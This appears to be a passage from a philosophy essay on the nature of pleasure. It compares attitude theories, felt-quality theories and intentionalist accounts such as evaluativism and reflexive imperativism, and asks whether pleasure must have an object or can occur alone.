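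On the second definition, the pleasure is the warmth, not the desire for it. Heathwood says that he is not identifying sensory pleasures with desires or any other intentional state. The desire has an object, but the warmth may have none. An attitude theorist of this kind can therefore agree with Hamilton that a bodily pleasure is about nothing, and even that it represents nothing. He only has to deny that it could be a pleasure in a mind with no attitude towards it. He can even allow an isolated pleasure, because a mind whose only experience is warmth could also have an unfelt desire for that warmth. Feldman's account of sensory pleasure leaves the same possibilities open. Attitude theories imply that every pleasure involves an attitude with an object, but not that the pleasure itself has an object.

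Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can want what he already has. Kenny cites Thomas Aquinas, who thought this as impossible as remembering what is happening now. If they are right, Heathwood's second definition implies that there are no sensory pleasures. Heathwood answers with the convincing example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain, and who wants it right where it is because the rain will wash it. Even if someone refused to call the miser's attitude a desire, Heathwood could define pleasure by that attitude under another name.

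Feldman raises a harder case, in which a scientist studying dizziness makes himself dizzy for his research. He later loses interest in the research but still wants to feel dizzy for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still be unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the man really favours the sensation for its own sake, he is attracted to it, which means he likes it and therefore finds it pleasant. Heathwood compares people who find this incredible to his mother, who can't bear the spicy food he loves but would be wrong to infer that he doesn't enjoy it.

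Heathwood's reply depends on the step from favouring something to being attracted to it, since a person can favour something with little feeling. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In a stronger sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them. If the scientist wants dizziness only in the first sense, Feldman is right that he need not enjoy it. If he wants it in the second sense, Heathwood's reply is much more plausible. But being genuinely attracted to something sounds like a way of feeling, so a theory that relies on it may have to appeal to how things feel to explain pleasure.

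A related worry is that the theory gets the order of explanation wrong. Most people would say that the woman wants the warmth because it is pleasant, while Heathwood has to say that it is pleasant because she wants it, which he admits is less intuitive. He can agree that she wanted the shower in advance because she expected to find it pleasant, which on his view means expecting to want the warmth when she felt it. But this doesn't explain why she wants the warmth while she is feeling it. Heathwood accepts this remaining difficulty because he sees no better explanation of what all sensory pleasures have in common. The strength of his defence depends on whether felt-quality theories are as hopeless as he believes.

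### Infants, rats and the contents of an attitude

A newborn baby drinking milk seems to feel pleasure. If Feldman is right, the baby must take pleasure in a state of affairs, perhaps that it is tasting milk, and must believe that this is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this requires the baby to represent propositions or attribute properties to itself, which young children and animals may be unable to do. Bennett Helm's theory requires even more, because it treats pleasures and pains as felt evaluations that depend on a wide pattern of a creature's other concerns. The encyclopedia argues that it is implausible that a kitten needs such a pattern to enjoy nursing, and adds that dying people may have lost most of their concerns and can still feel pain.

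Heathwood thinks desire is common enough to avoid the problem. He sees no good reason to deny that the animals capable of pleasure also have desires, and he notes that people readily say a rat ran to a trap because it wanted the cheese. But his definition requires that the rat, while tasting the cheese, want that taste sensation to be occurring, and a rat might want cheese all its life without wanting anything about its own sensations. Heathwood could answer that a rat can want "this" without having the concept of a sensation, as it can reach for something without having a word for it. That seems right, but "this" still has to be the taste and not the cheese. The rat's running to the trap doesn't show which one it wants, since it would run there in either case.

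A more general reply is that the attitude need not be a thought or a belief. On Penelhum's account, the baby can enjoy drinking without knowing or believing anything, as long as the drinking holds its attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia says much the same about suckling babies and prancing puppies. Such enjoyment still has an object, the activity, but its content need not be a proposition. This reply removes most of the difficulty about infants by dropping the belief that Feldman and Heathwood both include in being pleased that something is so.

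Buscicchi and van der Deijl point out that dropping the requirement of belief leaves less to distinguish an attitude theory from its rivals. If an attitude involves neither belief nor thought, and perhaps consists partly in a good feeling, it counts as an attitude mainly because it has an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stance of openness or welcoming that normally attaches to whatever a person is doing but might also occur with no object. Someone who accepts this possibility has abandoned the view that pleasure is always an attitude towards something. The case of the baby that has finished its milk doesn't settle the matter, since it may be enjoying something or may just be content.

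### Two days that feel the same

In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz use "attraction" to stand for desire, liking or whatever other attitude the theorist prefers. They argue that every attitude theorist faces a problem, whether or not attraction necessarily goes with certain feelings. If it does, anyone attracted to something must have one of those feelings, and anyone who has one must be attracted to something.

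Suppose that attraction makes no difference to how an experience feels. It might, for example, be a disposition to try to make something continue. Pallies and Dietz imagine Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park with rollercoasters, good food and friends. Twin Amy has a day that feels exactly the same to her, but she lacks Amy's dispositions. An attitude theorist has to conclude that Twin Amy gets no pleasure from her day, and that if she is disposed to make everything stop, her day is miserable, even though it feels exactly like Amy's. Guy Kahane calls such a pair *hedonic inverts*.

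The reverse case is more persuasive. Bob has painful haemorrhoids. He loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe, is left by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels the same in every detail. If attraction is not tied to any feeling, Twin Bob could be attracted to everything Bob wants to stop, and Twin Bob's day would be extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz say they do not know what it would mean for this to be true.

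An attitude theorist might point out that Amy's dispositions affect her experience. Because she wants more rides, she wonders which queue is shortest, and Twin Amy would not. This makes inversion unlikely but still possible. To rule it out, the theorist has to take the other option and say that a difference in attraction always brings a difference in feeling.

He might instead argue that inversion happens all the time, since one person loves a beer that another can't stand, though it tastes the same to both. Pallies and Dietz answer that the taste may be the same while the whole experience differs, because the person who hates the beer may also feel disgust. Similarly, Heathwood's mother was right that her experience of a vindaloo was terrible, but she wrongly assumed that her son's was like it. But Twin Bob's experience is stipulated to be exactly like Bob's, including the inner voice telling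 him that he is a fraud.

Another argument that inversion is possible depends on the claim in dispute, that pleasure is distinct from how things feel. It uses a principle usually credited to David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If attitudes and experiences are distinct, it follows that any attitude could go with any experience.

The best remaining reply is to accept inversion as a consequence of the theory. Anyone who thinks that pleasure is not a matter of feeling should expect people who feel the same to differ in how much pleasure they get. Heathwood already allows that a person who failed to notice his own desire could have a pleasure without knowing it, and Twin Bob is an extreme case. The reply is consistent, but it gives no reason to believe that Twin Bob is enjoying himself. A pleasure, in the sense used here, has to feel good, and it is very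 hard to see how Twin Bob's experience could. Someone might still accept this result if no other theory could explain what pleasures have in common.

### Attitudes that feel like something

An attitude theorist can avoid inversion by saying that attraction has a feel of its own. Amy and Twin Amy could not then feel the same while having different attitudes. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, recommended a similar change to Feldman's view, arguing that a pleasure with no feel is implausible.

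Most attitude theorists rejected felt-quality theories because they could find no feeling common to the pleasures of a warm bath, a tense tennis match and a good piece of reasoning. But if every pleasure involves a feeling of attraction, they should have found that feeling in all three. Pallies and Dietz conclude that the objection is just as strong against the theory that pleasure is an attitude with a feel as against the theory that it is a feeling.

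They consider several ways of avoiding this result. Attraction might have more than one feel, such as enthusiasm and yearning, which do not resemble each other, but a felt-quality theorist can also say that pleasure has more than one feel, such as satisfaction and excitement. The different feelings of attraction might belong together because each underlies the same disposition to continue what one is doing, but a felt-quality theorist can say the same of the feelings of pleasure. An intermediate position does not help either. If the feeling is necessary for attraction but not sufficient, Twin Amy could have it without being attracted to anything, so inversion is still possible. If it is sufficient but not necessary, somebody else could have a wonderful day without it, and that person could have a miserable twin.

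The argument removes the main reason for preferring an attitude theory to a felt-quality theory, unless the theorist accepts Twin Bob. It does not refute attitude theories, and Pallies and Dietz do not claim that it does. They doubt that the variety of pleasures is a serious problem for anyone. There may be other reasons to prefer an attitude theory. Heathwood argues that desire explains why pleasure has an opposite. Wanting something to be so is the opposite of wanting it not to be so, whereas middle C is not the opposite of any other sound. This advantage remains even if wanting has a feel.

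On the hybrid theory in Lin's (2020) *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, an experience can be a pleasure both because of how it feels and because of its relation to its subject's favourable attitudes, provided that those attitudes themselves feel a certain way. The woman in the shower feels the warmth and also feels her liking for it. Lin argues separately that the variety of pleasures does not refute felt-quality theories, even when the objection is put in an especially serious form. So the hybrid theory can accept the second side of the dilemma with little difficulty. Pallies and Dietz also read Lin as suggesting that introspection counts against a shared feeling of pleasure but not against a shared feeling of attraction. They find this unconvincing, since the feeling of attraction is at least as hard to detect on a rollercoaster as the feeling of pleasure. They seem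 to be right, but the hybrid theory does not need this suggestion if the variety of pleasures is not a good objection to felt-quality theories.

Suppose a hybrid theorist holds that every pleasure has an object. Now imagine another woman whose whole experience feels just like that of the woman in the shower, including the felt liking, but whose liking is not directed at anything. If Pallies and Dietz are right about Twin Bob, people who feel exactly the same cannot differ radically in how much pleasure they have. So she has about as much pleasure as the woman in the shower, but her pleasure has no object. The hybrid theorist has to say that she is impossible, because nothing could feel like liking unless it were liking for something. An intentionalist, who thinks that what an experience represents fixes how it feels, has some reason to say this. Anyone else would have to explain why a feeling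 that usually comes with an object could never come without one.

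## Pleasure as a felt quality, and whether it can occur alone

Twin Bob's day feels exactly like Bob's, so it is natural to conclude that his day is just as miserable, whatever his attitudes are. Felt-quality theorists generalise from judgements like this one. They think the warmth of a shower could be a pleasure to someone who had not yet formed any attitude towards it, just because of how it felt.

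On this view a pleasure need not be about anything. This doesn't imply that pleasure could occur with nothing else in the mind, since a quality can be about nothing and still be unable to occur without other qualities. Whether pleasantness is such a quality depends on which felt-quality theory is right.

### A feeling or a tone

According to the *distinctive feeling* theory, there is a distinct feeling of pleasure, and an experience is pleasant if it contains some of it. G. E. Moore seems to have believed this in 1903, when he wrote that pleasure is "one definite thing, absolutely indefinable" and the same in all its kinds. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, thinks very few people hold this view.

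In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2013) set out to revive that theory. On his version, the feeling runs all through a pleasant experience rather than being added to it from outside. Sunbathing on a quiet beach and drinking a cold beer on a hot day are both pleasant because each contains many tiny instances of the feeling. In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Bramble adds that something a person feels might also count as a pleasure by being, on its own, an instance of the feeling.

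Most felt-quality theorists think instead that pleasantness is a *hedonic tone*, a quality that experiences of many kinds can have. In *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, Broad (1930) considered this quality indefinable but perfectly familiar, and he counted as a pleasure any mental event that has the pleasant form of it. He compared treating pleasures as a special kind of mental event to dividing human beings into men, women and blondes. Hope and the smell of a rose are both pleasures, though they are otherwise quite different.

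Broad also divided mental events into those directed at objects and those, if any, that are not. He thought every emotion is an emotion towards something, but he found it plausible, though not certain, that some bodily sensations are directed at nothing. Since he thought events of both sorts could have a hedonic tone, he left room for objectless pleasures. But he also wrote that a mental event with hedonic quality "will always have other qualities as well". A headache, for instance, has its own "headachiness" as well as being unpleasant, and it may also throb or stab.

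Other philosophers and psychologists have described the tone differently. Karl Duncker, in *On pleasure, emotion, and striving* (1941), wrote of the degree to which pleasantness saturates an experience. Roger Crisp compares being enjoyable to being coloured. Red and blue are both colours, although nothing about red is blue, and a bath and a tennis match can both be enjoyable without resembling each other in any more specific way. Aaron Smuts says that pleasant experiences are those that feel good.

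### The heterogeneity problem

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, considered whether pleasure is a quality of feeling, as sweetness is. The only thing he could find in common among pleasures, from the coarsest to the most refined, was that people who feel them apprehend them as desirable. Derek Parfit took a similar view in a passage that Moen (2012) quotes in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, hearing music, working out an intellectual puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and concluded that they share no distinctive quality.

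This is the *heterogeneity problem*. As an argument against felt-quality theories, it has three premises:

1. If a felt-quality theory is true, all pleasures share some quality of feeling.
2. If all pleasures shared a quality of feeling, people who compared them carefully would find it.
3. People who compare them carefully do not find it.

It follows that no felt-quality theory is true.

Some philosophers deny that a felt-quality theory needs a single shared quality. Broad suggested that pleasantness might come in several forms, as red comes in several shades, and Bramble describes a theory on which there are many feelings of pleasure and any one of them is enough to make an experience pleasant. This reply may not solve the problem. Shades of red look alike, and if the forms of pleasantness also feel alike, pleasures do share a way of feeling. If they don't, the theorist has to explain what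 makes them all forms of pleasantness. The easiest explanation is that people like them all, but that explanation is an attitude theory.

Others think that careful comparison does reveal a common quality. Crisp says this quality is feeling good, and that his opponents miss it because they look for something like sweetness or an itch. Moen points out that people easily rank pleasures, placing eating bread below eating cookies and above eating flour. Someone who keeps eating bread may enjoy four slices, feel indifferent to the next two, and find it unpleasant to go on past the seventh. These examples show that pleasures differ in degree, but the difference could be in how strongly people desire them, because attraction also varies in strength, as Moen accepts.

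Parfit's list also includes a father who is pleased that his child is happy. Like the reader of the news about bednets, he may feel nothing at that moment, so a felt-quality theorist need not count his state as a pleasure.

Bramble's main reply is that all pleasures could share a quality that people fail to find. If sunbathing and beer each contain the feeling in tiny amounts, and in different patterns, nobody should expect to notice it in one and recognise it in the other. He also argues that people often overlook what they feel, and quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about the sense of smell until losing it. Life then lost much of its savour, and the patient realised that the smells of people, books and the spring had been a rich background to everything else. The patient may be wrong about how pleasant those smells were at the time. But people probably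 have some pleasures they do not notice, and if so, failing to find a common quality is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Finding a quality and having it alone

Cheong (2026) gives a more general reply, arguing that the heterogeneity problem gets most of its force from an *isolatability requirement*, which says that if a felt quality makes an experience a pleasure, it must be possible to isolate that quality. Cheong thinks that this requirement treats pleasantness too much like a sensation, and that both defenders of a distinctive feeling and defenders of a hedonic tone can reject it.

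That seems right, though the two groups would reject it for different reasons. Aydede gives believers in a tone one reason. Nobody can attend to the speed of a fast waltz without attending to the waltz, yet anyone can tell that a fast waltz and a fast tango are both fast. Similarly, a person who looks for the pleasantness of a strawberry's taste ends up attending to the taste, but can still tell that the taste and a massage are both pleasant. Bramble needs a different reason, because he thinks the feeling of pleasure is an ingredient of the experience. He can say people fail to isolate it because its instances are too small and scattered.

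This debate concerns what people can pick out by attending to their experience, which neither settles nor is settled by whether pleasantness could exist without any other experience. A listener at a symphony may be unable to pick out the violas, even though they could play by themselves. She can easily attend to how loud the orchestra is, but the loudness could not continue after the orchestra had stopped. If Cheong is right, felt-quality theorists can answer an objection to their view, but they still have to say whether pleasantness could occur alone, as the sound of the violas could, or only as a feature of something else, as loudness does.

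### Loudness needs a sound

Shelly Kagan argued in 1992 that pleasantness may be like loudness, which is a dimension along which sounds vary rather than a kind of sound. A person can rank a symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp by volume although they are otherwise very different. Perhaps hiking, listening to music and reading philosophy vary in pleasantness in the same way. Kagan was answering the heterogeneity problem, but his comparison also suggests how pleasantness could lack an object and still depend on other qualities.

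The loudness of a thunderclap is not about anything, but it cannot occur without the thunderclap. A loud sound must also have some other audible quality, such as a pitch or a rumble. If pleasantness is to experiences as loudness is to sounds, there can be pleasant warmth, pleasant music and pleasant thinking, but no experience that is pleasant and has no other quality. Broad gave no reason for writing "always", and this would be one.

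The argument rules out pleasantness with no other felt quality, but it allows a pleasure to be the only experience in a mind. A mind could contain a single experience of pleasant warmth, just as a single loud note can be the only sound in a room. That experience would still have a second quality, warmth. Someone who imagines a mind that contains only bliss may be imagining an isolated experience of this kind or pleasantness with no other quality, and only the isolated experience is like the note.

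Kagan argues that pleasantness is like loudness because people can rank very different things by either. But people can also rank tea, wine and lemonade by sweetness, and sweetness does not seem to need another flavour to go with it. Sugar dissolved in water tastes sweet and of little else. So the fact that experiences vary in pleasantness does not show that pleasantness depends on other qualities. The comparison with loudness gives a clear model of how it could depend on them, but a defender of the model needs some further reason to think that it does.

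Bramble thinks that pleasantness does not fit the model of loudness. If someone sitting in a park gradually gets bored, the pleasantness of sitting there may fall to nothing while the rest of the experience continues. But if someone turns the volume of a tune down to nothing, she no longer hears the tune. This is a real difference, but it shows only that an experience can continue without pleasantness, not that pleasantness can occur without some other kind of experience.

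The difference may also come from comparing pleasantness with loudness rather than temperature. Zero loudness is silence, but water at zero degrees Celsius still has a temperature. If experiences run from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant, as Moen's slices of bread suggest, the bored person's experience is at the midpoint of the scale. This answer is weaker if pleasantness and unpleasantness are two quantities that a person can feel together, since a neutral experience might then have neither.

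Moen gives a further reason for treating pleasantness as a dimension of experience. He rejects the theory that a pleasant experience consists of a sensation and a separate hedonic part, because the sensation and its tone feel like one thing. But they might feel like one thing even if they were two, just as an orchestra can sound like one thing to a listener who can't pick out the violas. Duncker's explanation of why a toothache spoils a beautiful view supports the dimension view a little better. He thinks the main reason is that the toothache absorbs the sufferer so much that she can't give herself over to the view, rather than that the two experiences have opposite tones. If he is right, her pleasure ends because the experience that had the pleasant tone has ended. But Bramble could accept this too, since her experience of the view might have caused the feeling of pleasure that ran through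 it.

### Pleasures that seem to be nothing but pleasant

Bramble's examples of euphoria, orgasm and "just plain feeling good" would refute Broad's claim if Bramble has described them correctly. He uses them against attitude theories, which he thinks require some neutral feeling for the attitude to be directed at. He finds it hard to imagine any part of an orgasm that could be felt without being pleasurable, and concludes that such experiences seem to be "pure pleasurableness".

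Bramble's theory makes such experiences easier to accept than Kagan's comparison does. If the feeling of pleasure is one feeling among others, it seems able to occur without them, as dye can exist without cloth. Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things supports this. A mind might then contain the feeling of pleasure without warmth, sound, thought or any other felt quality. Bramble does not discuss such a mind, but his theory gives no reason to think it impossible.

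The examples are less convincing than the theory. An orgasm could have qualities besides pleasantness even though nobody can imagine part of it without its pleasantness. Pitch and loudness are different qualities, for instance, though it is hard to imagine hearing a pitch at no loudness. An orgasm also has a place in the body, and it builds up and subsides. If the reports of anhedonia that Massin cites are accurate, some people feel an orgasm without enjoying it, so part of the feeling remains without the pleasure.

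Euphoria is a better example because it has no obvious place in the body. But if euphoria and quiet contentment both consisted only of the feeling of pleasure, they could differ only in amount, and mild euphoria would be the same as contentment. They seem different, since even mild euphoria is restless. Bramble could say that the restlessness belongs to thoughts and bodily feelings that come with euphoria. He would then have to admit that what people ordinarily call euphoria is never the pure feeling alone. He could avoid this by adopting Broad's suggestion that pleasantness comes in several forms, but then there would no longer be one feeling of pleasure.

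Bramble answers the heterogeneity problem by arguing that people make large mistakes about their own experience. If they do, he can't rely much on the fact that an orgasm seems purely pleasant. Duncker's explanation of why it seems that way allows that the experience contains something besides pleasantness, which people overlook. He thought that lust is so saturated with pleasantness that it has taken over the name of pleasure, presumably thinking of the German word *Lust*, which means both.

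### Pleasantness as a way of having a sensation

Aydede thinks felt-quality theorists have lacked a good model of hedonic tone, and he offers one. On his *adverbial* view, pleasantness is a way of having a sensation, as quickness is a way of dancing. Different sensations, such as a taste and a touch, are like different dances, such as a tango and a waltz. Just as either dance can be done fast, at a moderate speed or slowly, either sensation can be had pleasantly, neutrally or unpleasantly. Pleasant sensations can therefore differ as much as tangos and waltzes do and still have something in common that people can feel.

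The model also describes what happens in the brain. When a woman tastes a ripe strawberry, her brain filters and amplifies information about the flavour in ways that incline her to seek more of it, prepare her to act, assess its importance to her and affect her future preferences. It also passes some of the results to the systems she thinks with, so she may judge that she likes the strawberry. Aydede calls this processing *p-desiring*. It resembles desire in drawing her towards the taste, but it does not require her to think about her own sensation. A rat tasting cheese could p-desire the taste without meeting Heathwood's requirement that it want that very sensation to be occurring.

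Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, explains how this pleasantness relates to objects. Sensations respond to physical features such as heat and odour, and many represent them. In his view, people do not ordinarily think of pleasantness as representing a further feature of the strawberry. But the pleasantness makes the flavour attractive, which attracts the woman to the fruit. So pleasantness has no object of its own, but it comes with a sensation that usually has one. This is close to the view Massin saw Brentano drifting towards, that pleasure is a tone of an act of sensing.

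Aydede concludes that pleasantness cannot exist without a sensation, as smiles cannot exist without faces. This follows if pleasantness is a modification of sensation, because a modification needs something to modify. But he supports that premise partly by arguing that pleasantness is not itself a sensation, and a thing can be neither a sensation nor a modification of one. Bramble's feeling of pleasure might be an experience of this kind. The adverbial view is a good account of how pleasantness could depend on sensation, and its ability to explain why pleasant things attract people counts in its favour, but it does not refute the claim that pleasantness can occur by itself. It also covers only *sensory* pleasure, which people feel solely because of the sensory qualities of an experience, so a cheerful mood might not need a sensation even if the pleasure of tasting a strawberry does.

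If Aydede is right, a mind could still contain one pleasant sensation and no other experience. He thinks p-desiring happens mostly outside consciousness, so the systems that made the sensation pleasant would not have to add experiences of their own. But those systems would have to exist. If matter produced a sensation of warmth but had nothing like motivation, action or learning, it could not p-desire the warmth, so the warmth would not be pleasant.

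### Moods as changes to other experiences

*What Makes Up a Mood Experience?* (2017) proposes a similar account of moods. It holds that what it is like to be in a mood depends wholly on how the mood changes the feel of a person's other experiences. When Emily wakes up cheerful, for example, the light through the curtains is more pleasant than it was on Friday, the sheets are more comfortable and the thought of breakfast is more inviting. On this account, her cheerfulness involves no feeling beyond these changes.

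This would explain why Emily cannot say what she is cheerful about. Her cheerfulness affects nearly everything she experiences, so no one thing stands out as its object. Her mood may still have content. *What Makes Up a Mood Experience?* argues that moods can seem to have no objects even if their phenomenal character reduces to intentional content.

On this proposal, Emily could not be cheerful if she had no other experiences, just as there could be no inflation if nothing had a price. If she no longer experienced the light, the sheets, her thoughts or her body, her mood would have nothing to change. A mind might still contain a single sensation of warmth, made more pleasant in the way that cheerfulness makes things more pleasant.

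Emily might object that her cheerfulness feels like one thing that lasts all morning, while the light, the breakfast and the walk to the shops come and go. The proposal can explain this if something in her brain alters each new experience in the same way, since what lasts need not be an experience. It is harder to explain why someone would say that he felt cheerful although everything else felt as usual. He may have failed to notice a change, or there may have been none. This is hard to settle by studying ordinary moods, because people who are awake and cheerful nearly always have other experiences for the mood to change.

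Whether a mood can occur alone depends partly on how it affects other experiences. Gallegos (2017), in *Moods Are Not Colored Lenses*, criticises the popular idea that moods work like coloured lenses through which people experience particular things. A lens exists even when nobody is looking through it, so if moods were like lenses, the fact that they colour other experiences would not show that they depend on those experiences. But if Emily's mood is the tint that everything has taken on, it cannot exist without something to tint.

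## Pleasure as representation or command

A coffee drinker may enjoy her first cup but not her third, although the coffee tastes the same. Intentionalists hold that the content of an experience fixes how it feels, so if drinking the first cup felt better, the two experiences must differ in content. Both represent the same bitterness, heat and aroma, so some further content has to account for the pleasantness.

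Intentionalists have proposed two kinds of content for pleasure. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, illustrate them with two sentences. "Ben is closing the door" has *indicative* content, which is true or false, while "Ben, close the door!" has *imperative* content, which is neither true nor false but can be satisfied if Ben closes the door. *Evaluativists* think that a pleasant experience has the indicative content that something is good, and *imperativists* think that it has imperative content, roughly an order to get more of something. If either theory is right, every pleasure has content, though some pleasures may still lack an object distinct from themselves.

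### Representing something as good

Philosophers developed evaluativism mainly for pain. Bain (2012) argues in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* that when someone steps into a scalding bath, her experience represents a disturbance in her foot, and her pain is unpleasant because the experience also represents that disturbance as bad for her. On this view, people with pain asymbolia represent the disturbance but not its badness. An evaluativist could give a similar account of people who feel an orgasm without enjoying it.

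Bain leaves open what this badness is. He reports that Brian Cutter and Michael Tye identify it with a tendency to impede the body's proper functioning. They also think that an experience represents what it tracks, which is roughly what causes it when everything is working normally. On this view, a pain is false if there is no disturbance or if the disturbance is harmless. For example, someone who has lost her feet may feel a phantom pain that represents a foot as being in a bad state, and the pain hurts even if she knows that the representation is false.

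An evaluativist has to reverse this account for pleasure, so that the pleasure of a warm bath represents some condition of the bather's body as good for her. This works fairly well for warmth, food and drink. It even plausibly explains why diet drinks taste good, since they seem nourishing even though they are not. It works less well for music. An injury is an obvious candidate for what a pain represents, but it is unclear what bodily benefit a listener's pleasure in a string quartet would represent. If there is none, the theory implies either that her pleasure is an error or that it represents some other kind of good.

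Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, avoids this difficulty by defending a version that covers pleasure from the start. He thinks that valence represents *adaptive value*. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as food when hungry, orgasm, and signs of being liked. Other things, perhaps including music, acquire value by becoming associated with these. Valence represents value by its magnitude, without a concept of goodness. Carruthers compares this to the impression that one group of things is larger than another, which people and many animals can have without counting. An infant or a rat could therefore have such pleasures.

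Carruthers argues that valence has this content because it carries information about adaptive value, and because this explains its role in learning and choice. If an apple tastes better than someone expected, for example, her brain raises the value it has stored for eating apples. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he adds that pleasures, like beliefs, have correctness conditions.

It is less clear when a pleasure is incorrect. If adaptive value means a contribution to fitness now, a couple's pleasure in sex with contraception may misrepresent the sex's value, since it does not help them reproduce. But Carruthers also says that the value of orgasm is innate, because of its role in our ancestors' fitness. If value depends on this history, the couple's pleasure may be accurate.

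Suppose that a drug makes a woman feel wonderful, although nothing good has happened to her and the drug does her no good. Evaluativists can treat her pleasure, like phantom pain, as a misrepresentation. On Bain's account, extended to pleasure, her experience falsely represents a condition of her body as good for her. On Cutter and Tye's account, the drug sets off a state that normally responds to things that help the body to function, so it wrongly represents such a thing as present. On Carruthers's account, the drug raises a signal that normally tracks adaptive value, so whatever she is attending to seems better than it is. All three accounts allow a false pleasure to feel as good as an accurate one.

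So the drug is not a counterexample to evaluativism, but it is hard to say what the woman's pleasure represents as good. A hallucinated dagger appears to be somewhere, while a drug might produce the positive signal without attaching it to anything. Carruthers accepts that a mood can have a chemical cause, but he thinks moods are directed at the world, so everything seems good to a cheerful person. An evaluativist could say instead, as Mendelovici does about elation, that the experience represents goodness without attributing it to anything.

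### Orders to get more of something

The pleasure of eating chocolate seems to move people to eat more without any further desire, while merely seeing the chocolate does not. Imperativism, which treats pleasure as a kind of command, offers a simple explanation, since the function of a command is to get someone to do something.

Manolo Martínez proposed that the unpleasantness of pain is an order to do something about the body. If someone scalds his hand, for example, the order is to end the disturbance in his hand. According to Barlassina and Khan Hayward, Martínez treats pleasures similarly, so the pleasant taste of chocolate includes the order "Get more chocolate!" On this view, a pleasure is directed at an ordinary object in the world, such as chocolate.

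Barlassina and Khan Hayward object that severe hunger also contains an order to get food, yet it is unpleasant. Martínez could describe it as an order to stop having an empty stomach, which sounds more negative. But a person obeys that order by putting something in her stomach, so the two descriptions differ only in wording. Mild hunger contains the same order and may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. These are good objections, because the theory relies on the difference between getting more and getting less to distinguish pleasure from displeasure. Carruthers adds that an urge to act and the valence that accompanies it are separate effects of the brain's appraisal of a situation, as with a hiker's urge to run from a bear and the unpleasantness of her fear.

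An imperativist could say instead that the command concerns a sensation. Barlassina and Khan Hayward attribute this view to Colin Klein, quoting a passage in which he calls unpleasantness a second-order imperative directed at a sensation. Carruthers, however, says that Klein has an imperative theory only of the sensory part of pain and explicitly states that he has no theory of its painfulness.

The view implies that the pleasure of tasting wine involves two states, the taste and a separate command to get more of it. If the command is what feels good, it directs the drinker towards a taste that does not itself feel good, whereas people want more of what is pleasant. If the taste is what feels good, the theory is like Heathwood's, with an urge in place of a desire. Barlassina and Khan Hayward object to this version that a smoker may have an urge to feel smoke on the back of her throat, and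 feel it while she has the urge, but get no pleasure from it.

They conclude that the command must be part of the experience it concerns. On their theory, *reflexive imperativism*, an experience is pleasant because it includes a command with the content "More of the experience of which this command is a part!", or "More of me!" for short. In a pleasant neck sensation, one part represents the state of the neck and another is this command. Different pleasures share the same kind of command and differ in their other parts.

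The command theory deals with the drug case more simply than evaluativism does. The drug makes the woman feel wonderful by producing an experience that contains the command. Commands are neither true nor false, so her pleasure involves no mistake even if nothing good is present.

Barlassina and Khan Hayward suggest that a brain state might have the content "More of me!" if its biological function is to produce more of the experience to which it belongs. An animal that found a mate by some new strategy would have a pleasant experience and repeat the strategy to get more of it. They suppose that simple creatures such as snails don't have pleasures, but Carruthers cites evidence that pond snails can learn from good and bad outcomes. He doubts that this is a serious problem for the theory, because a state could refer to an experience without any concept of experience, much as the word "this"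 refers to something without describing it.

Carruthers's main objection is that the command is unnecessary. If valence already represents adaptive value, scientists can explain learning and choice in terms of value alone. Barlassina and Khan Hayward use the command to explain how pleasure can motivate people directly. Carruthers thinks it motivates them indirectly, by influencing their decisions, but he admits this difference does not strongly favour either theory.

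Carruthers also argues from the location of valence in the brain. If valence were a command, he would expect to find it near the areas that plan movements or maintain goals, but positive valence depends largely on the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. This is some evidence against imperativism, though the theory does not specify where in the brain a command to prolong an experience should be.

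### Whether "More of me!" is an empty loop

On Barlassina and Khan Hayward's theory, a pleasant sensation in the neck is about the neck, but its pleasantness is directed at the whole experience. Hedonic intentionalism requires a pleasure to have an object distinct from itself, and here only the sensory part of the experience has such an object, the neck.

They also allow for an experience with no sensory part, consisting only of the command, which would then be directed only at itself. They think some misery may be like this, and cite a stroke patient who had an unpleasant feeling he could not describe. Carruthers answers that the patient felt it somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, so it was about a part of his body. A pleasure that consisted only of the command would have content, and its object would be the pleasure itself.

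Whether the command is strictly about the experience that contains it depends on what "more" means. In the summary of *Loopy regulations* (2019), Barlassina and Khan Hayward say that the pleasure of tasting morning coffee leads people to drink more, which gives them another pleasant experience. A command to get another experience of the same kind concerns something beyond the present one. In *More of me! Less of me!*, they say that each command is for more of the very experience that contains it. That experience can last longer but cannot happen twice, so only a command to prolong it is strictly about the experience itself.

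A pleasure of this sort looks like one of Massin's empty loops. But his objection that a pain of the same form would feel no different does not apply, because "More of me!" and "Less of me!" are different commands.

His complaint about emptiness is harder to assess. "Obey this order!" is empty because nothing would count as obeying it. But a sign that reads "Do not remove this sign" is also about itself, and people can obey it by leaving it on the wall, because the sign is a piece of metal as well as an order. Similarly, an experience might be a brain state that can last for a longer or shorter time. An order to prolong it would then refer to something definite, and so would not be empty.

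The view that pleasure is a command for more of itself may still fail to explain why pleasure feels good. For an intentionalist, the feeling has to come from the content, and here the content is only that there should be more of the state that has it. Bain illustrates the problem with Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds switched off. An observer who knows this can predict what the man will do, but cannot see what he thinks is good about doing it. Someone who is moved to prolong a state seems to be in the same position if the state's only feature is that it moves him to prolong it. People in bliss can usually add that it feels wonderful. Barlassina and Khan Hayward would reply that feeling wonderful consists in having the command. That is consistent, but it is hard to see why such a command should feel wonderful instead of merely insistent.

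### Why good news should feel good

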